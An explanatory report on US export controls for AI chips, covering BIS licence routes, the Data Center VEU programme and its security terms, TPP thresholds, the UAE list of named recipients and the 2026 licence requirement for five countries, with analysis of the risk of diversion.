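# Exempting Trusted Facilities from AI Chip Export Controls: Access for Science and the Risk of Diversion

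## How chip export controls and their exemptions work

The United States restricts exports of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Exporters need a licence, which is government permission for a particular transaction, to send these chips to many destinations and to some buyers anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses).

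A trusted-environment exemption is any rule that lets a vetted recipient or facility receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The term does not appear in the regulations, but several quite different legal mechanisms in them have this effect. Supporters want research and business to continue in places where officials would otherwise review every order. The main concern is diversion, the movement of an exported good to an unauthorised place, user or use.

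The EAR govern shipments out of the United States, sales from one foreign country to another ("reexports"), and changes in who holds a chip or how it is used within a foreign country ("transfers (in-country)"). A chip therefore remains under US rules long after it leaves the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, BIS also claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with US technology. In practice, this includes the products of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

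### Destination, user and use

The simplest licence requirement depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a country in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). The exception is a country that also appears in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the chip rules name Macau alongside it. Membership of D:5 follows the State Department's embargo list. BIS removed Cambodia in February 2026, for example, to match a State Department decision from November 2025.

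On November 19, 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it regards as diversion risks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Exporters may ship to almost any other country without a licence if the user and the use raise no problem. A university in Germany that orders Nvidia servers therefore does not need an exemption.

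Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. For example, they need a licence to sell a Chinese firm's German subsidiary chips that they could sell to a nearby university without one. BIS restated the rule in guidance in May 2026, and Mondaq (2026) concludes that exporters cannot rely on the recipient's address alone.

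Part 744 of the EAR adds requirements that depend on how an item will be used. The March 2024 text, BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), covers military uses, military-intelligence uses and certain supercomputers. In November 2026, BIS added data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies. Most of these requirements apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use, which under the EAR includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Exporters therefore cannot avoid the requirements by ignoring warning signs, but the control still depends heavily on what they find out.

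### Four routes for a lawful shipment

When a destination requirement applies, an exporter can satisfy it or be exempted from it in four ways. These differ most in who does the checking and when.

The ordinary form of permission is the individual licence. The exporter describes the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and officials decide before anything ships. They start from a published policy. In the October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) presumed approval for most of the listed destinations and denial for Macau and Group D:5. A licence can also carry conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, with conditions on both the seller and the recipient. The seller may send China and Macau no more than half the volume of the product that it ships for use in the United States, and a US laboratory must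 test the chips first. The recipient must check who its own customers are, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network.

A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that exporters can use without applying. The exporter decides whether a shipment meets the conditions, ships it, and keeps records. The exporter is responsible for almost all the checking, so BIS may learn of a mistake only afterwards. Some exceptions involve the government slightly more. For example, the Low Processing Performance exception, which BIS created in January 2025 for small orders, required a certification from the recipient and notices to BIS, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

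An exception spares the exporter the wait for a licence and the chance of a refusal, but it does not necessarily save paperwork. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS estimates that a licence application takes about half an hour to fill in, while using an exception takes an hour and a half.

Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, US agencies examine a named foreign company once, before its first order, and exporters may then send it specified goods without individual licences. The programme is older than the chip rules. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes how BIS extended it to data centres in every destination where chips needed a licence, except those in Group D:5. BIS could ask data centre operators about their customers and security, and host governments also had to give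 assurances, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Recipients had to keep meeting the terms after approval. The exporter has the smaller role of making sure that the goods and destination match the authorisation.

The newest route is a list of named recipients to whom exports need no licence, whereas a VEU authorisation satisfies a licence requirement that still applies. BIS created such a list for the UAE in July 2026. Officials vet each company before listing it, and the exporter must then confirm that the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) and every end user are on the list. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that purchasers and intermediaries need not be listed. An unvetted middleman could therefore handle the chips on the way. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) accordingly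 tells exporters to keep fully screening parties and end uses.

They also have a legal reason to do so, because the user and use requirements of Part 744 apply even to exports to companies on the UAE list. An exporter who knows that a listed company will use the chips for a foreign military-intelligence service still needs a licence.

### Total processing performance

Some of the rules depend on an amount of computing power, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP comes out the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps the rating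 from jumping when a chip works with shorter, less precise numbers.

For a group of chips one adds up the ratings, which gives "aggregate TPP". Two thresholds come up repeatedly:

- **12 million TPP** is the level in the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve restricted-country companies. Divided by 15,832 it comes to 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.
- **26.9 million TPP** was the amount that one customer could receive in a year under the Low Processing Performance exception. It comes to about 1,700 H100s, and the White House described it in those terms at the time.

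WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) correctly notes that the new threshold is less than half the old allowance, but the two measure different things. The old allowance limited how many chips a customer could receive in a year. The new threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre, or several linked ones, makes available to companies from restricted countries.

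A fixed amount of TPP also corresponds to fewer chips with each new generation of hardware. According to estimates in National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, are enough to exceed 12 million TPP. Because TPP is a rate, a customer with 800 H100s has the same TPP whether it keeps them for a week or a year.

### Chips, computing power and results

Export controls on AI chips are meant to keep certain parties from gaining a capability, which they could do in more than one way. The most obvious is to get the chips themselves, when someone resells them or ships them onward to a company that could not lawfully buy them. The destination and user requirements address this risk, and regulators who exempt a vetted recipient are judging that it will keep its chips.

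A restricted user can also get computing power without obtaining the chip, by renting time on it over a network. For years BIS treated this remote access as outside the rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity isn't exporting anything, because it sends its customer no commodity, software or technology. The data-centre control of November 2026 narrows that position for AI chips by regulating what the holder of the hardware may do with it.

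Export controls can also cover the results of the computing and the know-how behind it. For AI, the most valuable result is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that weights should be controlled as well as chips because model designs and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while a new set of weights is much harder to produce. BIS never enforced that control and has now deleted it.

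The remaining control on know-how is the older "deemed export" rule, which treats disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry's association, lists conference presentations, e-mails and facility tours among the ways this can happen. But the rule covers only technology on the control list, and most of what a scientific laboratory computes on AI chips is not on it.

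Exemptions based on a site's security rely on measures such as guards, cameras and chip counts, which protect against theft and resale of the chips. These measures don't stop a customer in another country from using the chips remotely, and they do little to stop someone from sending trained model weights out over the network.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, restricting exports to China. It cited concerns about military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. A second rule, in October 2023, extended the licence requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, added the headquarters test for companies from restricted countries, and created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing.

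The 2023 rule extended the controls to most of the Middle East. A year later, on October 2, 2024, BIS opened an exemption for data centres, the Data Center VEU, to what its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* calls "preapproved trusted end users".

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirement according to a country's tier, with 18 close allies in the top tier. The rule also added the control on model weights and several new licence exceptions, and split the Data Center VEU into "universal" and "national" versions, the latter with limits per country. Exporters had until May 15 to comply.

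They never had to, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", and ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that chipmakers and countries in the lower tiers had opposed it. The 2022 and 2023 controls stayed in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) stressed. The text of the Diffusion Rule also remained in the EAR, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

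A draft replacement went to other agencies for comment in late February 2026 and disappeared from the government's tracking site in March. According to *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* in Tom's Hardware, the draft would have allowed quick approval of orders for up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and required larger buyers to admit US inspectors.

The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that created the data-centre control and the requirement for the five additional countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) list what BIS kept and removed. Together, the rule and the UAE list leave the following position in December 2026.

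| Exemption | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General VEU programme | Validated end-user status | In force |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Licence exception, for making chips and hardware | In force |
| UAE government and listed companies | Named list | In force since July 10, 2026 |
| US-headquartered recipients in the five countries added in November | Exclusion from the licence requirement, with monthly reports by the supplier | In force since November 19, 2026 |
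| Data Center VEU | Validated end-user status | Gone |
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization | Licence exception, for close allies | Gone |
| Low Processing Performance | Licence exception, for small orders | Gone |

National Law Review and Holland & Knight do not list Notified Advanced Computing, the 2023 exception, among the removals. The Data Center VEU was the only exemption that BIS had based on the security of a particular data centre. For companies that want to run AI chips in the UAE or the five newly controlled countries, the remaining exemptions depend on who the recipient is.

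## The case for licence-free exports to vetted facilities

The US government set out its case for trusted-environment exemptions in the October 2024 rule that created the Data Center VEU and the January 2025 rule that rebuilt it. In the first, BIS said AI had large benefits and dangers. Foreign militaries could use it to plan faster or to watch whole populations, but doctors could use it to monitor patients at home, and schools without enough teachers could use it for lessons. BIS kept its controls on chips but argued that, in some of the countries where exporters needed a licence, chips could go to "highly trusted environments" and support "technological discoveries and the development of new tools that improve the world".

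In January 2025 BIS went further, arguing that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless vetted organisations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips, or the models themselves. It said these organisations might find uses that American firms would miss, and might help the benefits reach more people. Its examples included drug development, climate modelling and personal tutoring. BIS offered no measurements to support these predictions. It did not make scientific work a condition of approval, so both commercial cloud providers and research institutes could apply.

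BIS acknowledged that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. It argued that conditions on the recipient could reduce the risk enough to make the benefits worth having.

### The premises

Officials did not lay the argument out formally, but it depends on five claims:

1. A few large sites hold most of the computing power that matters.
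2. Operators can secure a large site, and officials can keep count of the chips in it.
3. One deep review of an operator is worth more than many shallow reviews of single orders.
4. The threat of losing its status gives an operator a strong reason to keep to the terms.
5. Access to US chips keeps partner countries on US hardware.

Evidence could show any of the five to be false, though what counts as a better review is partly a matter of judgement. The argument also depends on a decision about how much diversion to accept in return for how much benefit, which evidence can inform but not settle.

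BIS supported the claim about large sites by pointing out that training the most advanced AI models requires large clusters of chips working together. It observed that leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and that they planned clusters many times larger by 2030. Few companies can afford buildings on that scale. BIS expected the October 2024 rule to lead to only ten applications.

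This is good evidence that frontier training happens at large sites, but weaker evidence about where most chips are, because a country could have one enormous cluster and still have thousands of chips in universities, offices and small data centres. Small numbers of chips also matter. BIS based its earlier controls on the view that military and intelligence services could use even small quantities of advanced chips. If a site with 100,000 H100s lost 1% of them, the 1,000 missing chips would together exceed the 12 million TPP threshold for BIS's November 2026 control on data centres.

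The second claim seems plausible. A large data centre has a fixed address, a limited number of entrances and a list of employees, all of which a reseller of loose chips may lack. The operator also has its own reasons to keep track of its equipment. However, BIS gave no figures for how often inspectors catch a missing chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its case on efficiency as much as security. In a 2024 press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, it explained that data centres would meet strict requirements "up front", after which exporters could ship to them without "multiple individual export licenses". Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, promised rigorous vetting. Thea Rozman Kendler, then assistant secretary for export administration, said that data centres with the highest security standards would get "facilitated access"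 to American technology.

A deep review gives officials more information than a licence application, which describes a transaction. Applicants for Data Center VEU status had to describe their customers, network and staff. But officials can also demand all this before they grant a licence, so the security benefits of thorough vetting don't depend on an exemption. Under the draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026, for example, buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed pre-authorisation before applying for a licence and would have had to disclose how they used the hardware, Tom's Hardware reported.

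An exemption mainly adds predictability. A company planning a data centre years ahead wants to know that chips will arrive when the building is ready, but under individual licences each order needs a new decision. The company may accept intrusive conditions in return for certainty. An exemption also lets officials spend their time on unfamiliar buyers instead of repeat orders from companies they already know. The drawback is that a review goes out of date. An operator may change its owners or customers after approval, and officials then depend on its reports and their own checks to find out.

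The threat of losing status works best on a company that expects to keep buying. AI chips improve quickly, so an operator without access to the next generation would soon fall behind its competitors. The threat would not deter a shell company set up to buy one batch of chips. BIS has shown that it will withdraw status. In 2025, according to the Federal Register, it removed companies in China from the older VEU programme for chip factories. The threat is weaker if an operator has already bought all the chips it wants, or if it expects to lose its status for political reasons however well it behaves.

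The last claim is about American industry. BIS argued that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that American developers may need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers. Its January 2025 terms also made the preference for American hardware a condition, requiring applicants to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies in Macau or Group D:5. An approved operator would therefore have agreed to avoid Chinese AI chips. The claim also depends on what operators would do if the United States turned them down, which is harder to know.

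### Applying for Data Center VEU status

The Data Center VEU put these ideas into practice in most detail. An operator, or an exporter on its behalf, began by sending a request to BIS. BIS asked for the information that it already required from other VEU applicants, such as ownership, business with governments and militaries, the items wanted and the addresses where they would be used. It then added questions for data centres:

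- who the current and potential customers were, unless the law prevented the operator from naming them
- what dealings the operator had with organisations on the Entity List (foreign parties that need a licence for specified US goods) or the Military End-User List
- who could enter the building or log in to the systems, and how the operator monitored them
- how much computing power each intended use required
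- how the network was built and who provided its services
- how the operator would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

The question about computing power let reviewers spot orders that were too large for their stated purpose. A hospital group that asked for 20,000 chips to read X-rays, for example, would have had to explain why it needed so many.

A person with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement agreeing to the programme's restrictions and to on-site reviews by US officials.

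The request went to the End-User Review Committee, which is chaired by the Department of Commerce and includes members from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The committee considered the operator's compliance record, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent chip diversion and the misuse of computing power, and the host country's own export controls. It could require officials to visit before approval.

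BIS also told interested operators that their national government would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the technology would be used safely and securely. A company could therefore meet every technical condition and still fail because its government would not cooperate. This made the review partly diplomatic, and slower than a check of the site alone would have been.

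If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter naming the permitted items and setting conditions based on the risks of the case. It then listed the operator and its locations in the EAR, where any exporter could check them. Before a first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a certification from the operator covering the end use and the operator's compliance with the programme. The two companies also had to agree in writing on when the exporter would notify the operator of shipments, so that both had a record of them.

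The operator could use the chips only at its own authorised facilities. To move them to another site in the same country, it needed authorisation for that site too. BIS treated the information in the application as a continuing promise, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, even while the application was pending.

### Security, counting and limits on use

In October 2024 BIS left most of the security standards to the individual approval letter. In January 2025 BIS wrote them into the regulations as a common set of terms, which included the following:

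- Guards had to patrol at all hours, or the site needed a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The server area could have no windows.
- The site had to meet cybersecurity requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline that US agencies use for unclassified cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year.
- The operator needed hardware and software to detect tampering, and procedures to keep anyone from seizing the chips.
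- Shipments needed a documented chain of custody and an inventory check on arrival. The operator had 30 days to report a theft or loss.
- Staff with unescorted access had to go through vetting. Former employees of the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country could not have such access, and people who had worked for companies from those places needed extra vetting.

The operator and its parent and subsidiary companies also had to have no ties, including joint research, to military and military-intelligence end users. They had to disclose investments from restricted countries, except very small stakes in companies listed on allied stock exchanges.

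Some terms concerned model weights, which someone can steal without touching a chip. The operator had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so most useful connections would have needed the narrow interface.

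Every six months the operator had to report its inventory and when it had received the chips. The January 2025 terms added a count for each facility, including chips that had failed or gone missing and those the operator had moved or resold. Such chips stopped counting towards the operator's allowance, so a dishonest operator could have sold a working chip, reported it as broken and ordered a replacement. BIS required verifiable disposal procedures, which would have let an auditor check such reports. Applicants for National status also had to show how they could verify that their chips were still in the authorised country, for example by timing signals to secure servers nearby.

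BIS could inspect records and visit sites, but neither rule set a minimum number of visits. The programme's deterrent effect would therefore have depended on how many inspectors BIS could send.

In January 2025, BIS began counting chips more carefully but loosened the reporting requirements on their use. Under the October 2024 rule, operators had to describe in each half-yearly report how they were using their computing power and what each customer was doing with it. The later version dropped both descriptions and required only operators with National status to list their customers.

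The limits on customers also permitted many uses. In 2024 BIS suggested conditions that would bar access by people working for organisations or countries of concern, and cap the computing power available to such organisations. The 2025 terms prohibited support for restricted countries' military and intelligence services, and uses that enable human rights abuses. They also prohibited operators from training the most advanced controlled models outside the United States and 18 allied countries, or for companies headquartered elsewhere. But they did not prohibit operators from renting out chips for inference (running a finished model). BIS said it would restrict this only if it imposed equivalent limits on data centres in the United States.

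An operator that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide. BIS could also refuse it further chips and licences, and pursue other penalties under US law. These sanctions mostly affect future supply. They would not by themselves recover chips that had already left the facility, or undo work a customer had already completed on them.

### Universal and National status

A company's location determined which version of the January 2025 programme it could use. Companies could apply for Universal status if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries. National status was open to companies from almost everywhere else, but not Macau or Group D:5 countries. Companies from allied countries could also apply for National status, with some limitations.

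| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One authorisation for all permitted countries | A separate authorisation for each country |
| Limit on computing power | A share of the company's worldwide total | A fixed amount per company in each country |
| New data centre | Notice to BIS 180 days before shipments begin | New authorisation if in another country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required in the application and every six months |
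| Extra conditions | None beyond the common terms at approval | Possible, depending on the location's risks |

Both National and Universal status depended on relations between governments. BIS granted National status only if the United States and the host country had an arrangement. If either government ended it, a National holder could lose its status, and a Universal holder could lose its right to operate in the country.

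If different companies owned and operated the chips, both needed authorisation. In many data centres, one company owns the building, another owns the chips and others rent time on them, so reviewing only the building's owner would have missed those who control the computing.

The limits for Universal holders were meant to keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. Holders could place no more than 25% of it in other countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

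National holders had a set allowance that rose over time. BIS aimed to keep each company's allowance in a country about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. The amounts in TPP are exact multiples of 15,825, which is almost the rating of an H100, so BIS seems to have started with round numbers of H100s and converted them.

| Period | Allowance per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
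|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These were totals for installed chips, so a company could not add one quarter's allowance to the next. They were still generous compared with the limits on companies without VEU status in countries outside the allied group. Apart from small orders, which had their own exception, those companies had to share 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would deny further applications. Governments that gave suitable security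 assurances could have the amount doubled.

BIS intended the contrast to encourage companies to apply for VEU status and accept its conditions. It did not count National VEU holders' chips against the country's shared amount, and it allowed several holders in one country. Three holders could together have installed 960,000 H100s there by 2027. The allowances limited how many chips each company could install in a country, but the country's total could grow with each new approval.

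### An operator with 100,000 chips

Suppose that an American company with Universal status owned 100,000 H100s, including those of its parent and subsidiaries. At 15,832 TPP each, its total would be 1.583 billion TPP. Because the chips are identical, the percentages apply directly to their number:

- at least 50,000 chips in the United States
- at least 75,000 in the United States and the 18 allied countries together
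- at most 25,000 in all other permitted countries
- at most 7,000 in any one of those other countries.

To use its full 25,000, the company would have to spread them over at least four countries, since 7,000 chips in each of three countries come to only 21,000. A Japanese company with the same number of chips could put its entire allied share of 75,000 in Japan, because only American companies had to keep half at home.

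The limits were percentages of a company's worldwide total, so expanding at home allowed it to install more chips abroad. To put 10,000 H100s in a single country outside the allied group, a company would have needed about 143,000 worldwide. These limits suited the largest cloud companies, which already had most of their data centres in the United States or allied countries. A small company that specialised in, say, the Gulf would have struggled to meet them.

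The calculation depends on the mix of chips, because BIS measured TPP. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 chips were B200s, rated at roughly 36,000 TPP each. The total would rise to about 1.99 billion TPP, and 7% of that is 139 million. The company could then place about 8,800 H100s or 3,900 B200s in one country outside the allied group.

Under National status, a company with its headquarters and all 100,000 of its H100s in the UAE would have been over its allowance for most of 2025. The allowance would have risen to almost exactly 100,000 in the fourth quarter and to 320,000 by the end of 2027. The American company could put only 7,000 chips in the UAE under its Universal status. In exchange, it could open sites in several countries under one authorisation, without giving BIS a customer list.

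### Whether the design was ever tested

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved any data centre before it abolished the programme. BIS said companies could apply from the day of the announcement in September 2024. The list of approved companies it published with the rule contained only holders of the older, general status in China and India, as one would expect at the programme's launch.

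The January 2025 terms never took practical effect. They were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said "has never been enforced" when it withdrew the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is unclear from that statement whether any operator had gained approval under the 2024 version.

To show that the design worked, supporters would need several years of chip counts and inspections from approved data centres. An absence of known diversion is not enough, because a programme with no participants would also have none. Critics would need to show that an approved operator lost or misused chips, or that the conditions kept suitable operators from applying. The programme's abolition is poor evidence either way, because BIS removed it along with the rest of a framework that the new administration opposed.

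Even if BIS had approved all ten of the applicants it expected and at first found no diversion at any of them, the true diversion rate could still have been high. If each site had an independent one-in-four chance of diversion and inspectors caught every case, the chance of ten clean results would be 0.75^10, or about 6%.

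## The exemptions in force, which name companies

BIS abolished the Data Center VEU before anyone could judge how well it worked. The two newer exemptions for companies that run AI chips are the UAE list of July 2026 and the exclusion for American companies in the five countries that BIS added in November. BIS does not approve particular buildings under either exemption, and it does not vet the companies that use the exclusion.

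### The UAE list

In the July rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5, the group of closer partners. The move alone would have let almost any buyer in the UAE obtain AI chips without a licence, but BIS kept a licence requirement and waived it for the recipients on its list.

| Recipients | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
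|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | Yes | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a licence exception for close partners that covers some military items, satellites and other dual-use goods. BIS expects the American companies to use it partly for security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, at their new data centres.

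Government agencies qualify without applying, but state-owned corporations, contractors and organisations with government grants do not. A company that builds an AI system for the Ministry of Defense, for example, needs its own approval to receive chips for the job. If the ministry bought the chips and the contractor ran them, the exporter would have to ask whether the contractor was also an end user, because the waiver applies only when every end user is on the list.

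G42 is an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 is its cloud-computing business. The approval of the eight American companies covers their subsidiaries, but the entry for G42 lists only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Other companies in the group apparently need their own approval.

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days from the date the rule took effect. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. It did not define a US company, so it is unclear whether they would have to move their headquarters, change their owners or simply incorporate in the United States. The note attached to the list is stricter than this explanation, because it ends the approval on that date even if the companies have become American, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. After expiry, new shipments would need a licence,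 but the rule would not make G42 give up chips it had already received.

The law firm Covington (2026) also pointed out a drafting gap in the July rule. BIS regulates AI chips in two classes, and it wrote the waiver into the licence requirement for the less powerful class only. For the most powerful chips, including those used to train AI models, companies had to rely on BIS's introduction to the rule and on cross-references in the list. Covington thought BIS meant the same waiver to apply to both classes. In November BIS rewrote the requirement for the more powerful class. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement now covers the UAE only where the July rule would require a licence.

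### How a company joins the list

A company in the UAE applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, which companies ordinarily use to find out how the regulations apply to them. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company the decision and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. American companies not already listed must go through the same process to receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

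BIS promised to weigh US national security and foreign policy interests when a company applies to use STA, including the company's compliance record and ability to comply. It gave no separate standard for companies that want chips. Officials may well apply the same test to both, but a company that wants chips can't tell from the rule what security it needs or what it must disclose about its customers.

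Thirty days would also be short for a first examination of a large data centre operator, especially if officials wanted to visit. It is more reasonable for a company BIS already knows from earlier licences.

Companies that are not on the list can still get chips. According to A&O Shearman, officials review licence applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that backs AI projects, is not on the list, but BIS promised it a favourable review. For many buyers, then, the main advantage of being on the list is predictability.

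BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year across everything it covers, including satellites and military goods. That number is a poor guide to how many chips are involved, because one application can cover thousands.

### Comparison with the Data Center VEU

Like the Data Center VEU, the UAE list depends on a single approval in advance, but the published terms differ on almost everything else.

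| | Data Center VEU (January 2025 terms) | UAE list |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets approval | The operator of the data centre, and the owner of the chips if different | A company or government agency |
| Sites | Officials know each authorised site | The list names no sites |
| Public security terms | Detailed rules on guards, networks, staff and tampering | None |
| Who reviews | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | Commerce, consulting State and the national security adviser |
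| Limit on computing power | A share of the company's total, or a fixed amount per country | None |
| Regular reports by the recipient | Chip counts every six months | None in the rule |

The list has a column for the addresses of G42 and Core42, but BIS marked it "reserved" and left it empty. The table of American companies has no address column. According to a note, approved companies may receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE, but this covers only goods under STA. G42 and Core42 cannot use STA, so BIS may have written the note for a different version of the list.

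Chips are harder to track after delivery when an exemption does not name sites. Shipping records show where a server first arrived. If a listed company later moves it to another of its own buildings in the UAE, the company apparently does not need permission, because neither the owner nor the use changes. An inspector who finds an empty rack would have to work out whether the company had moved the chips or lost them. The VEU's half-yearly count for each site would have given the inspector a figure to check against.

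Losing the Departments of Defense and Energy as reviewers may also matter, because Defense knows about military uses of computing and Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Commerce Secretary can still ask them for advice about an applicant for the UAE list, but does not have to.

Listed companies may still be as secure as VEU holders would have been. BIS may have agreed private conditions with them, and Microsoft or Google would guard an expensive data centre even without such conditions. But outsiders can't check private conditions, and an exporter can learn from the list only that a company is allowed to have chips.

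### The framework with the UAE and G42's assurances

BIS based the UAE's treatment partly on an AI cooperation framework that the United States and the UAE signed in May 2025. One of the UAE's commitments under the framework, according to BIS's July 10 announcement in *News and Updates* (2026), is to match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. This supports American construction but does not make chips in the UAE harder to steal. BIS also praised the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but did not say what the framework requires the UAE to do about it.

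Most of BIS's other reasons concern the alliance. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and BIS credited it with a key role in Operation Epic Fury and with more than $1 trillion of investment in the American economy. Two reasons bear directly on diversion. The UAE has its own controls on strategic goods, and BIS stations an export control officer there who works with local authorities. BIS acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit the country's new status and its busy ports and airports, but it gave no figures for inspections or past diversion.

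Earlier arrangements with G42 covered security in more detail. In 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the two companies signed an agreement that included assurances to both governments about how they would use and protect the technology. G42 later set up a compliance scheme for American chips called the Regulated Technology Environment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

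The July rule does not mention any of these commitments. G42 may still have to meet them, since a licence condition can still apply to chips received under that licence. But the rule does not apply the same conditions to chips that arrive without a licence. The list therefore doesn't show whether G42 must protect and report its newer chips in the same way as its older ones.

### The licence requirement for five countries

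The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A few pages later, it called the risk "unacceptable". BIS disclosed in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule.

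Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia. According to National Law Review, the region attracted attention because Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Their imports were well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Many of the chips went into data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, apparently legally. High imports can therefore occur without smuggling, so import figures alone do not show how much diversion there was.

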